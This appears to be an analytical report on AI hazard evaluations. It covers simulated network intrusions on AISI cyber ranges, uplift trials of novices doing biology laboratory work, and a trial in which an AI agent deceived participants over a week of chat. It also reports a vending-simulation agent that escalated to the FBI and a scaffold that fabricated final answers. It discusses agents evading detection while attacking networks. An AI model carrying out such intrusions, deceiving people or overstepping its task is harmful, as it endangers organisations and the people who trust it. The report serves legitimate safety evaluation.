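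They also found that the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In nearly all of these runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A test of a harmful activity would be even more likely to trigger such a filter, and a long test gives it more opportunities to trigger. These failures had nothing to do with the agent's abilities, so unless researchers separate these runs from the others, a capable agent can appear to be limited by task length.

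In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system, so a mistake only wasted time. Most of the tasks in these experiments are similarly harmless, and many are short. In a real intrusion or fraud, one mistake can end the attempt, so long harmful activities may be harder for an agent than harmless tasks that require as many steps and as much knowledge.

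## Simulated network intrusions

A cyber range lets researchers run a long harmful activity from start to finish without harming anyone. Most of the experiments described so far lengthened harmless tasks, scored parts of them or gave hints. On a range, the agent has to carry out a whole attack on a copy of an organisation's network, working towards a set goal without direction.

### From puzzles to whole attacks

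AISI started with smaller tests. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that AISI bet early on automated tests, partly because it often has little time to examine a new model before release. One such test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's challenges have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest, expert level usually calls for ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

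An agent could be excellent at puzzles but poor at attacking a network. A puzzle gives the agent one target and ends when the agent compromises it. In a network attack, the agent has to choose between many machines, remember what it found on each, work out which finding gives access to the next part of the network, and abandon routes that lead nowhere.

Among these hazards, network intrusion offers the most direct test of whether task length limits AI models, because researchers can simulate an entire intrusion on a computer. They can count the steps completed in each run, and ten runs on a large simulated network, or range, cost less than a thousand dollars. AISI can also compare each model's results on the range with its results on cybersecurity puzzles.

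### The first two ranges

AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The second, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and ends at an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, no one defends it, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

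AISI first compared seven models released over eighteen months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model at the start of that period, at a cost of about £65 per full attempt. At a steady rate, the number of steps would have doubled about every seven months. No public model had yet completed the attack.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent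 gains were not confined to one family of models.

By July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps and completed the attack six or seven times in ten, according to a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). About four months earlier, no public model could complete the attack.

Cooling Tower shows that the number of steps alone is a poor measure of difficulty. If every step within a simulation were equally reliable, finishing 6 of 10 attempts at 32 steps would imply that each step succeeds 98.4% of the time. Finishing 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower's seven steps would imply 84%, so a step there would be about ten times as likely to fail. The industrial equipment may not be the cause, since the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office part of the network. Perhaps each of the seven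 steps contains more work, or one of them requires a skill that the model only sometimes has.

### Steps completed against tokens spent

AISI plots the average number of steps a model has completed against the tokens it has used, up to a limit of 100 million. A 100-million-token run costs about $85 at Opus 4.5 and 4.6 prices, or roughly $4 for each hour an expert would need. In the April comparison, models kept making progress with more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still doing so at the limit.

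Under the two-way test, performance that improves with a larger budget suggests that task length is the limit. Some of the gain may come from knowledge picked up by trial and error, but AISI had built a workable route into The Last Ones, so a patient search would eventually find something.

GLM-5.2, a later model, broke the pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched Opus 4.6 at equal token use up to step 11, then stalled. AISI says the plots alone cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

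### Where the runs stop

In the chain model, the average number of steps completed determines how often the agent finishes, which gives a rough way to look for particular obstacles. For example, an average of 16 steps out of 32 implies a 22% chance of finishing.

| Model on The Last Ones | Average steps completed | Runs finished | Share the chain model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
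| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading American models, July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 79% |

Every model finished less often than its average implies. Chance could easily explain any one of these gaps. Even the least likely, for Opus 4.6, would occur about one time in twelve, which is how often an agent with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row. But all four gaps are in the same direction, which suggests that the runs tended to stop at certain stages instead of anywhere along the chain.

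There are two likely reasons. A few stages may be much harder than the others, perhaps because they need a skill the model lacks. Or the token limit may have cut off sound but slow runs, which would be a limit on length. The second reason fits Mythos Preview better, since it was still progressing when its tokens ran out, while the first fits GLM-5.2 better, since it had stalled.

### Equal on puzzles, unequal on attacks

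AISI's comparison of open and closed models comes close to holding skill fixed while task length varies. GLM-5.2, an open model that keeps up with Opus 4.6 on the puzzles, averaged 11 steps on the simulated attack The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and about the same as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the attack. If puzzle scores measure skill, both open models lacked something that matters only over many steps.

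AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the puzzle results because it has few ranges and many puzzles. It also did not tune its set-up to the open models, so a better scaffold might have narrowed the gap. The puzzles may not test the skill needed at step 12.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, never built a complete working attack from a software flaw in a separate test of 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models did so on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and concludes that the model has the capability but can't use it reliably. Finishing the range therefore did not require whatever Kimi K3 lacked in the other test.

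Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. An agent that got each of the range's 32 steps right at that rate would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos Preview finished three times in ten, so most of the steps must be far easier than an expert puzzle, or the model must repair most of its mistakes. This is further evidence that, for a small, undefended network with a planted way through, the main thing the models of early 2026 lacked was probably the ability to keep going.

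### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, which AISI reported on 1 December 2026, was meant to be much harder. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a route through it, so the agent had to find weaknesses the builders had left by accident.

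AISI ran three OpenAI models on it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models cost around $10 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it took fewer hours.

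Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that a model is reliable, but a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate on a chain as long as The Last Ones requires the model to get each step right 99.2% of the time, not counting mistakes that it notices and repairs.

The hours in the table are the agent's working time, so they do not give a time horizon. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI cannot precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It also objects to news coverage that compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range, since building a test and passing it are different tasks.

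Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but were in effect already inside the network. The first two ranges also started from inside the network, so none of the three has tested whether a model can break in from outside.

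The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network is harder to attack because it has fewer ways in, but easier because there is less to search. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

### From Sol to Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the Astra models followed within a few months. The change from no successes to success in every completed run could come from longer work, greater skill, or both.

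AISI's description points to skill. It reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", treating the network as an open problem, testing hypotheses about it, and building or repairing their own tools instead of only applying known techniques. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. However, its earlier ranges had planted routes, which gave models little reason to do research, so the new behaviour may be partly due to the new kind of test.

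This research also takes a long time. Most hypotheses about a well-built network will be wrong, and an agent has to test many of them while keeping track of which ones it has ruled out. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days. A model with the same ideas that couldn't sustain such a long run would stop early, repeat itself or run out of budget. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If so, it failed at least partly because the task was long.

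*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on the firm's own tests. CyScenarioBench covers whole attacks, including planning and recovery from mistakes, and the success rate on it rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. FrontierCyber tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, the success rate on it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level.

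Measured in odds, the gain was 3.9-fold on whole attacks and about tenfold, 2.4-fold and 3.1-fold on FrontierCyber. If only the ability to sustain long work had improved, whole attacks should have gained the most, but they did not clearly do so. The test is imperfect because finding an unknown flaw can also require sustained work.

These figures make a mixed explanation the most plausible. A model that solves a difficult range every time must be close to perfect at every stage, including the research and the routine work that follows. Sol failed nearly three quarters of Irregular's whole-attack scenarios, so it probably had a lot of room to improve at carrying a plan through, as it did at finding flaws. Improving at only one of these might have raised the number of successes from zero to a few, but hardly to eleven out of eleven.

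Some further runs with Sol would show the balance between the two:

- AISI could tell Sol which route an Astra model had found and leave it to carry out the attack. If Sol then usually finished, it had lacked the discovery. Like any hint, this one would also shorten the task, so the next test matters as well.
- AISI could start Sol at each stage in turn, from the state in which an Astra model had left the network. Failure only at the whole would point to length, and failure at one particular stage to a missing skill.
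- Sol could have as much time and as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra's longest run used, which would show whether it had merely run short.

The records of Sol's failed runs would show whether the runs stopped at one place or at many, which may already answer part of the question. The number of different routes the Astra runs took would also help. If they took several, the network offered more ways to succeed than a single long chain would, and Sol's failure looks more like a lack of skill.

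AISI plans a new version of the range with two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. This will let AISI measure breaking in separately from moving around once inside, but AISI will also need to vary what the agent knows to separate the effects of task length and skill.

The cause of the gain matters for forecasts of the other hazards. If the models improved mostly because they can keep working on a task for longer, the same improvement should help with any long task done on a computer. If they improved mostly because they got better at security research, we can infer much less about fraud and almost nothing about laboratory work.

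### What defenders would change

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching the network and responding, so the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. The NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be fairly easy to detect. Liu and colleagues, whose independent ranges include defences on individual machines, found that agents left warning signals when under defensive pressure. Their agents also varied a lot from run to run and struggled with the long series of steps that follow a first break-in.

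Longer attacks also give defenders more time to notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour. A 42.6-hour attack would go unnoticed 11% of the time, a 15.4-hour attack 45% of the time, and a 5.3-hour attack 76% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both always succeed on an undefended range, so GPT-6.2 Astra's only advantages there are speed and cost, but on a defended network its speed could determine whether an attack succeeds.

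An agent could also work more quietly, but the extra steps and waiting would lengthen the attack, and the agent would have to be more reliable to finish it. Researchers can't tell which effect is stronger until they test agents on a range that penalises them for being noticed. When AISI reported the April results, it said its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents.

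### Ranges that saturate on first use

After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI has revised its forecasts upwards several times this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so that length would double while a range like this was being built. If builders design a range to challenge the best model available when they start, newer models are likely to pass it at the first attempt once it is finished.

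A saturated range can still distinguish models by time and cost, as it did with the two Astra models, but it cannot show whether task length or lack of skill would stop the next model. AISI has not yet compared laboratories on Zero Energy, because all three models came from OpenAI.

AISI says that its results support OpenAI's view that the Astra models have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy resembles the second route. That route requires both skill and the ability to complete long tasks, so a model can meet it regardless of which of the two improved. Whether a network with nobody guarding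 it counts as a hardened target is open to argument.

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh describes the progress of the leading models as unrelenting and writes that it "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to Constantin, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The NCSC had reviewed the range's design, so its response is not an independent check on the test. Its advice is sound even if the range overstates the models' abilities. In April, AISI recommended security updates, strict access control and good record-keeping against models that could defeat only weakly defended networks. Seven months later, two models had defeated a network that followed many of the standard practices.

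## Trials of laboratory work

A cyber range can reproduce an intrusion almost completely, because a real intrusion also takes place on computers. Laboratory work has no equivalent test because somebody has to handle the liquids, cells and instruments. Researchers instead ask models questions about experiments or run uplift trials, in which people do the work with and without AI help. Models have outscored human experts on the questions, but in the largest trial so far they improved novices' laboratory results only slightly.

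### Waiting for results

A long laboratory protocol might need only a few dozen hours of an expert's attention, but it can take weeks because cells need time to grow and samples are sent out for analysis. A coding task that needs the same hours of attention involves almost no waiting, and an agent can finish it in one continuous session.

Results also arrive late. An agent that changes a program can usually test the change within minutes. A laboratory worker may learn days afterwards that something went wrong, and cannot tell from a dead batch of cells whether the cause was contamination, a bad measurement or rough handling. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that AI systems in biomedicine have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check a candidate solution with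 negligible effort, often as soon as a model produces it. Slow confirmation also makes it harder for models to choose new directions for AI research.

Delay limits the number of attempts. If each attempt at a procedure has an independent 20% chance of success and takes a week, eight weeks give an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt takes two weeks, the chance falls to 59%. An agent that had the same 20% chance per attempt but got a result every minute would almost certainly succeed within an hour. A laboratory worker can run several attempts side by side, but a fault in technique will probably spoil all of them.

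Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Even if a model lists the signs of healthy cells, a novice still has to recognise them under the microscope.

### Knowledge tests

Scientists with doctorates scored 44% on AISI's questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong. The best models scored almost 90% higher, which puts them at about 83%. In mid-2025 a model beat the experts for the first time at diagnosing problems, such as a contaminated dish, from photographs. A co-author of the largest uplift trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

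Novices with a model also do well when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from outside the sciences for written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 people with a technical background for coding and agent tasks that lasted up to 13 hours. Novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those without one (2.6 to 6.9 times), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, they did worse than the models alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models' answers.

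### The Active Site trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

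The five tasks were measuring small volumes accurately, keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and do all the work themselves, with as many attempts as they liked. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group a participant belonged to.

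| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but the only statistically significant gain was in cell culture among regular attenders. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them more people succeeded in the group with models than in the group without. Pooling all the tasks suggested that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

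These ranges are wide because so few people finished. For the core sequence, the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Active Site had sized the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rates it observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. By the kind of calculation Active Site used in planning, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably, nearly six times as many as took part.

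The tasks in the core sequence also depended only partly on each other. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, but Active Site supplied the DNA for that step, so failing at DNA assembly did not prevent them from attempting it. The trial therefore measured several separate skills. A real protocol, in which each stage uses the previous stage's product, would be harder to complete.

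### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

DNA assembly starts with a decision that requires no laboratory skill. Participants had the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and had to work out which ones would combine into the required product, and by what method. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made it look as if most failures happened during the laboratory work.

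In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and found instead that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of DNA assembly | People who got this far, of 77 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
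| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The success rate of the hands-on part was up to 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. If the 29 who chose correctly had made no mistakes at the bench, all of them would have finished. Wrong choices and poor handling therefore prevented about the same number of successes. The estimate of 25 is probably a little high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the bench.

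Many of the wrong choices resulted from the models' errors. Hong and colleagues report that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although participants with models made their first requests sooner, they got them right about as often as those without them. A novice would have difficulty noticing such errors.

Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge usually learned from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models managed it. DNA assembly and virus production had the lowest completion rates. Tacit skill still mattered, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. But the trial does not support the common view that the need for hands-on skill is enough to protect against misuse.

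### AISI's studies and a pilot

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a virology experiment. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (2.8 to 7.9). For example, if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, a little over half of the model group would have. AISI called a plan feasible if it scored at least five out of ten on a checklist, and then confirmed in a laboratory that some of the plans worked. The effect is much larger than any in the Active Site trial, but participants only had to write plans.

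AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the success rates, and the link between use and success may arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work more carefully. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at cell culture, although that estimate was too uncertain to contradict AISI's finding.

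*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot study in which ten people who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Those with an AI system did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. As in the larger trial, incorrect answers from the AI sometimes delayed people.

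### Choosing the next experiment

Anyone planning a long protocol has to interpret each result and decide what to do next, often from incomplete records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 such decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Agents received the records the laboratory had when it made its decision, but not the decision itself, and had to commit to a next step. Biologists checked the tasks, and each task had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents met about two in five of the criteria.

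Agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they apparently failed to see which evidence mattered. Extra working time did not obviously help. Claude Opus 5.5 spent a median of about 35 minutes on a task and GPT-6 Astra spent five, but they scored the same. An agent might lose marks for a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose, so the 41% score may understate how useful the agents' proposals are.

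Scores are higher when someone has already identified the problem. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes a test built from thousands of real experiments, in which models troubleshoot and improve protocols. Benchling sells laboratory software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* compared its specialised life-sciences model with its general one on real laboratory protocols.

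| Test | Source | Work tested | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabBench | Reilly and colleagues | Choosing the next experiment | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both about 41%, Grok 4.7 30%, Muse Spark 1.3 28%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 18% |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Benchling | Troubleshooting protocols | Claude Opus 5 59.2%, GPT-5.6 47.1% |
| LabWorkBench | OpenAI | Working with real protocols | GPT-Rosalind 63.2%, GPT-5.5 55.8% |

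The three tests have different tasks and marking schemes, so their percentages are not comparable. None of the tests is long in calendar time, because the agent receives all the evidence at once.

There is some evidence that a model can plan across slow rounds of real experiments. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure. The model proposed changes, analysed the laboratory results and proposed further changes, introducing a new mechanism over several rounds. This was one simple procedure, so it shows that such planning is possible but not how reliable it is.

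Sequitur Research has since used a simulation of a longer workflow to explore how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the test, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. This is the closest biological equivalent of a cyber range, but a simulation leaves out the physical handling and presumably most of the waiting, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of what the model could do in a real laboratory.

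### Robots and hired hands

An AI agent needs a robot or a person to do the physical handling in a laboratory, and for now a person still does it. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot in laboratory tasks, and acknowledges that the model is still far from a system that anyone would trust with a real experiment. Its tests leave out the drifting equipment, variable materials and contamination found in real laboratories.

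Automated laboratories already run some experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports doubts about whether they can be trusted to get the work right. Scientists at ordinary laboratories see a similar limit. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that these scientists use AI a great deal but consider it less helpful for bench work.

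A dependable automated laboratory would remove much of the need for manual skill, but experiments would still involve waiting. An agent running one would need to keep accurate records for weeks and resume work after each gap, so its ability to sustain a long task would matter much more than it does now.

### What limits a novice with a model

Under the two-way test, neither a longer time horizon nor more knowledge would let an AI complete a laboratory protocol on its own, because it cannot do the physical work. It is harder to determine what limits an AI and a person working together.

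The Active Site trial could not show that the models were length-limited, because the participants did the work that required persistence. They sent about 23 prompts a day, kept the notebooks and decided what to try next, so no model had to keep track of eight weeks of work. The failures that Rodriguez and colleagues traced were wrong answers to fairly short questions, so on DNA assembly the models were closer to knowledge-limited. Their users also lacked practical skill.

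Better advice on that one decision would have raised the completion rate for the whole sequence only a little. Of the 12 people in the model group who succeeded at DNA assembly, four also completed the other two tasks. If a third of the 25 successes estimated earlier had done the same, about eight of the 77 people in the group would have completed the sequence, or 11% instead of 5%. This estimate leaves out any effect of better advice on the other tasks, where the models may also have been wrong.

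A longer time horizon could still help indirectly. Choosing pieces of DNA is a computing task, and an agent that can work for longer has time to check its answer with software before a novice acts on it. o3, one of the models in the trial, had a 50% horizon of about two hours on software tasks, while the best agents now reach about a working week. Some of what looked like missing knowledge in 2025 may have been a failure to check answers. But a longer horizon on software tasks does not improve a novice's manual skill or make cells grow faster.

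Laboratory hazards currently fit poorly with the claim that long task completion is a shared limit on AI hazards. Models should get better at planning and troubleshooting as they get better at other long computer tasks, but results on LabBench suggest that choosing experiments is a separate weakness. No published trial has measured whether physical handling or the model's advice would limit a novice using a 2026 model. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

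### Reassurance or a lower bound

The trial can be read as reassuring. Participants in the group with models had an equipped laboratory, free materials, unlimited attempts, pay, and models without safety classifiers, yet about 94% of them failed to complete the core sequence. Somebody working in secret would have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, then carry the product of each stage into the next. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models would finish, about five times the actual share. Participants with models lost confidence in them between the second week and the last, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

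The same trial may also set only a lower bound on how much models can help people. Its models are more than a year old, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Participants worked four hours a day, could not study the tasks at home, and did not always use the models well. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

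Neither this trial nor the pilot included people with laboratory training, who are better at spotting bad advice and make fewer mistakes in the lab. If success depends on the quality of the plan multiplied by the quality of the bench work, as in the O-ring model, a better plan adds more successes among skilled workers than among novices. These trials therefore left out the groups that could benefit most. Company safety thresholds also give particular weight to help for novices.

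A low completion rate does not ensure safety when many people can try. Five of the 76 participants without a model completed the core sequence. If ten such novices worked independently under the same favourable conditions, there would be about an even chance that at least one would finish. Models did not measurably change the completion rate in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, which is well above the top of the range for mid-2025 models.

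The lower-bound reading is safer for judging current models, because the strongest reassuring evidence comes from models that people no longer need to use. A new trial could test this reading by giving some novices a 2026 model and others a written plan that experts had already checked. If the novices with the plan still failed most of the time, hands-on skill would be the limit, and better models would change little until robots improved or skilled workers helped. If most of them succeeded, the novices of 2025 mainly lacked correct instructions, which newer models can increasingly supply.

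## Trials of long-running fraud

A sustained fraud, unlike a laboratory protocol, involves no physical work, and each message is easy to write. A conversation of fifteen minutes a day for 60 days takes 15 hours of the fraudster's attention, well under the working week that the best agents can now manage on software tasks. The remaining difficulty is keeping the story consistent for the full 60 days, so fraud is a good test of whether length alone limits an AI.

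How consistent an AI must be to sustain a fraud depends on how readily the victim forgives contradictions. Suppose a fraud takes 1,800 messages, 30 a day for 60 days, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contradicting something the victim remembers. If one contradiction ends the deception, it has a 17% chance of lasting all 60 days. If the victim has a 90% chance of accepting an excuse for each contradiction, that rises to 84%. Trials therefore have to measure people's tolerance for contradictions as well as the AI's memory.

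### A week of messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which somebody builds a friendship or romance online before steering the victim into a fake investment. The researchers told participants that they would get to know two people over seven days, for research on how relationships form online, and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants learned only at the end that one of the two was an AI agent. Both partners sent only text, kept the conversation platonic and followed the same general plan. The agent's scaffold gave it summaries of earlier days. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the request for money.

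Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They rated the AI higher than the person on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Ten (46%) installed the app the AI suggested, and four (18%) installed the one the person suggested.

The compliance result is weaker than it looks. The same 22 people met both partners, so its strength depends on how many of them complied with both. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the person also complied with the AI, and 18% of the time if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, with the AI suggesting a productivity tool and the person a puzzle game. The human partners had only six hours of training, while real fraudsters have months of practice.

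The agent's mistakes matter more to the question of length than its advantage does. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and participants accepted an ordinary excuse. Some briefly suspected an AI, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. After the researchers revealed the truth, 20 of the 22 correctly identified the AI, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to hindsight. Some may have noticed earlier and kept chatting because the study required it. The AI had a clear advantage on emotional trust and felt connection, but its advantage was not statistically significant on reliability, the quality that consistency should affect most.

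Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon on software tasks was about an hour, generated most of the agent's conversation. Each participant spent at least an hour and three quarters with the agent, spread over a week, and the agent smoothed over its own mistakes. A software horizon is evidently a poor guide to how long an agent can maintain a relationship.

### What an ethical trial leaves out

Gressel and colleagues ended the trial after seven days to limit emotional attachment, screened volunteers for severe distress, and had staff review the chats twice a day. No participant lost money, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial therefore can't show whether an AI could keep its story consistent for months, or whether people would still trust it if it asked for their savings.

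The trial has biases in both directions. The participants came mostly from a university and probably knew more about digital deception than typical victims, so other people might trust the agent more. But they had agreed to chat every day, whereas the target of a real fraud can ignore a stranger from the first message. Ten people withdrew, for reasons the researchers consider unrelated to the study. If none of them would have installed either app, the rates among everyone who enrolled would fall to 31% and 13%.

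A longer trial would lose more people. If 31% of the remaining participants left every week, an eight-week trial would keep 5% of those who enrolled, so the researchers would have to enrol about 440 to finish with 22. A gentler trial could measure consistency alone by asking volunteers who know they may be talking to an AI to chat for several months and report every contradiction they notice.

### A year in a simulated shop

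For periods longer than a week, the best evidence comes from harmless simulations. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and price, and charged them $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that collapsed, typically after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. One agent wrongly concluded that it had failed, announced the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The collapses did not cluster around the point at which the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

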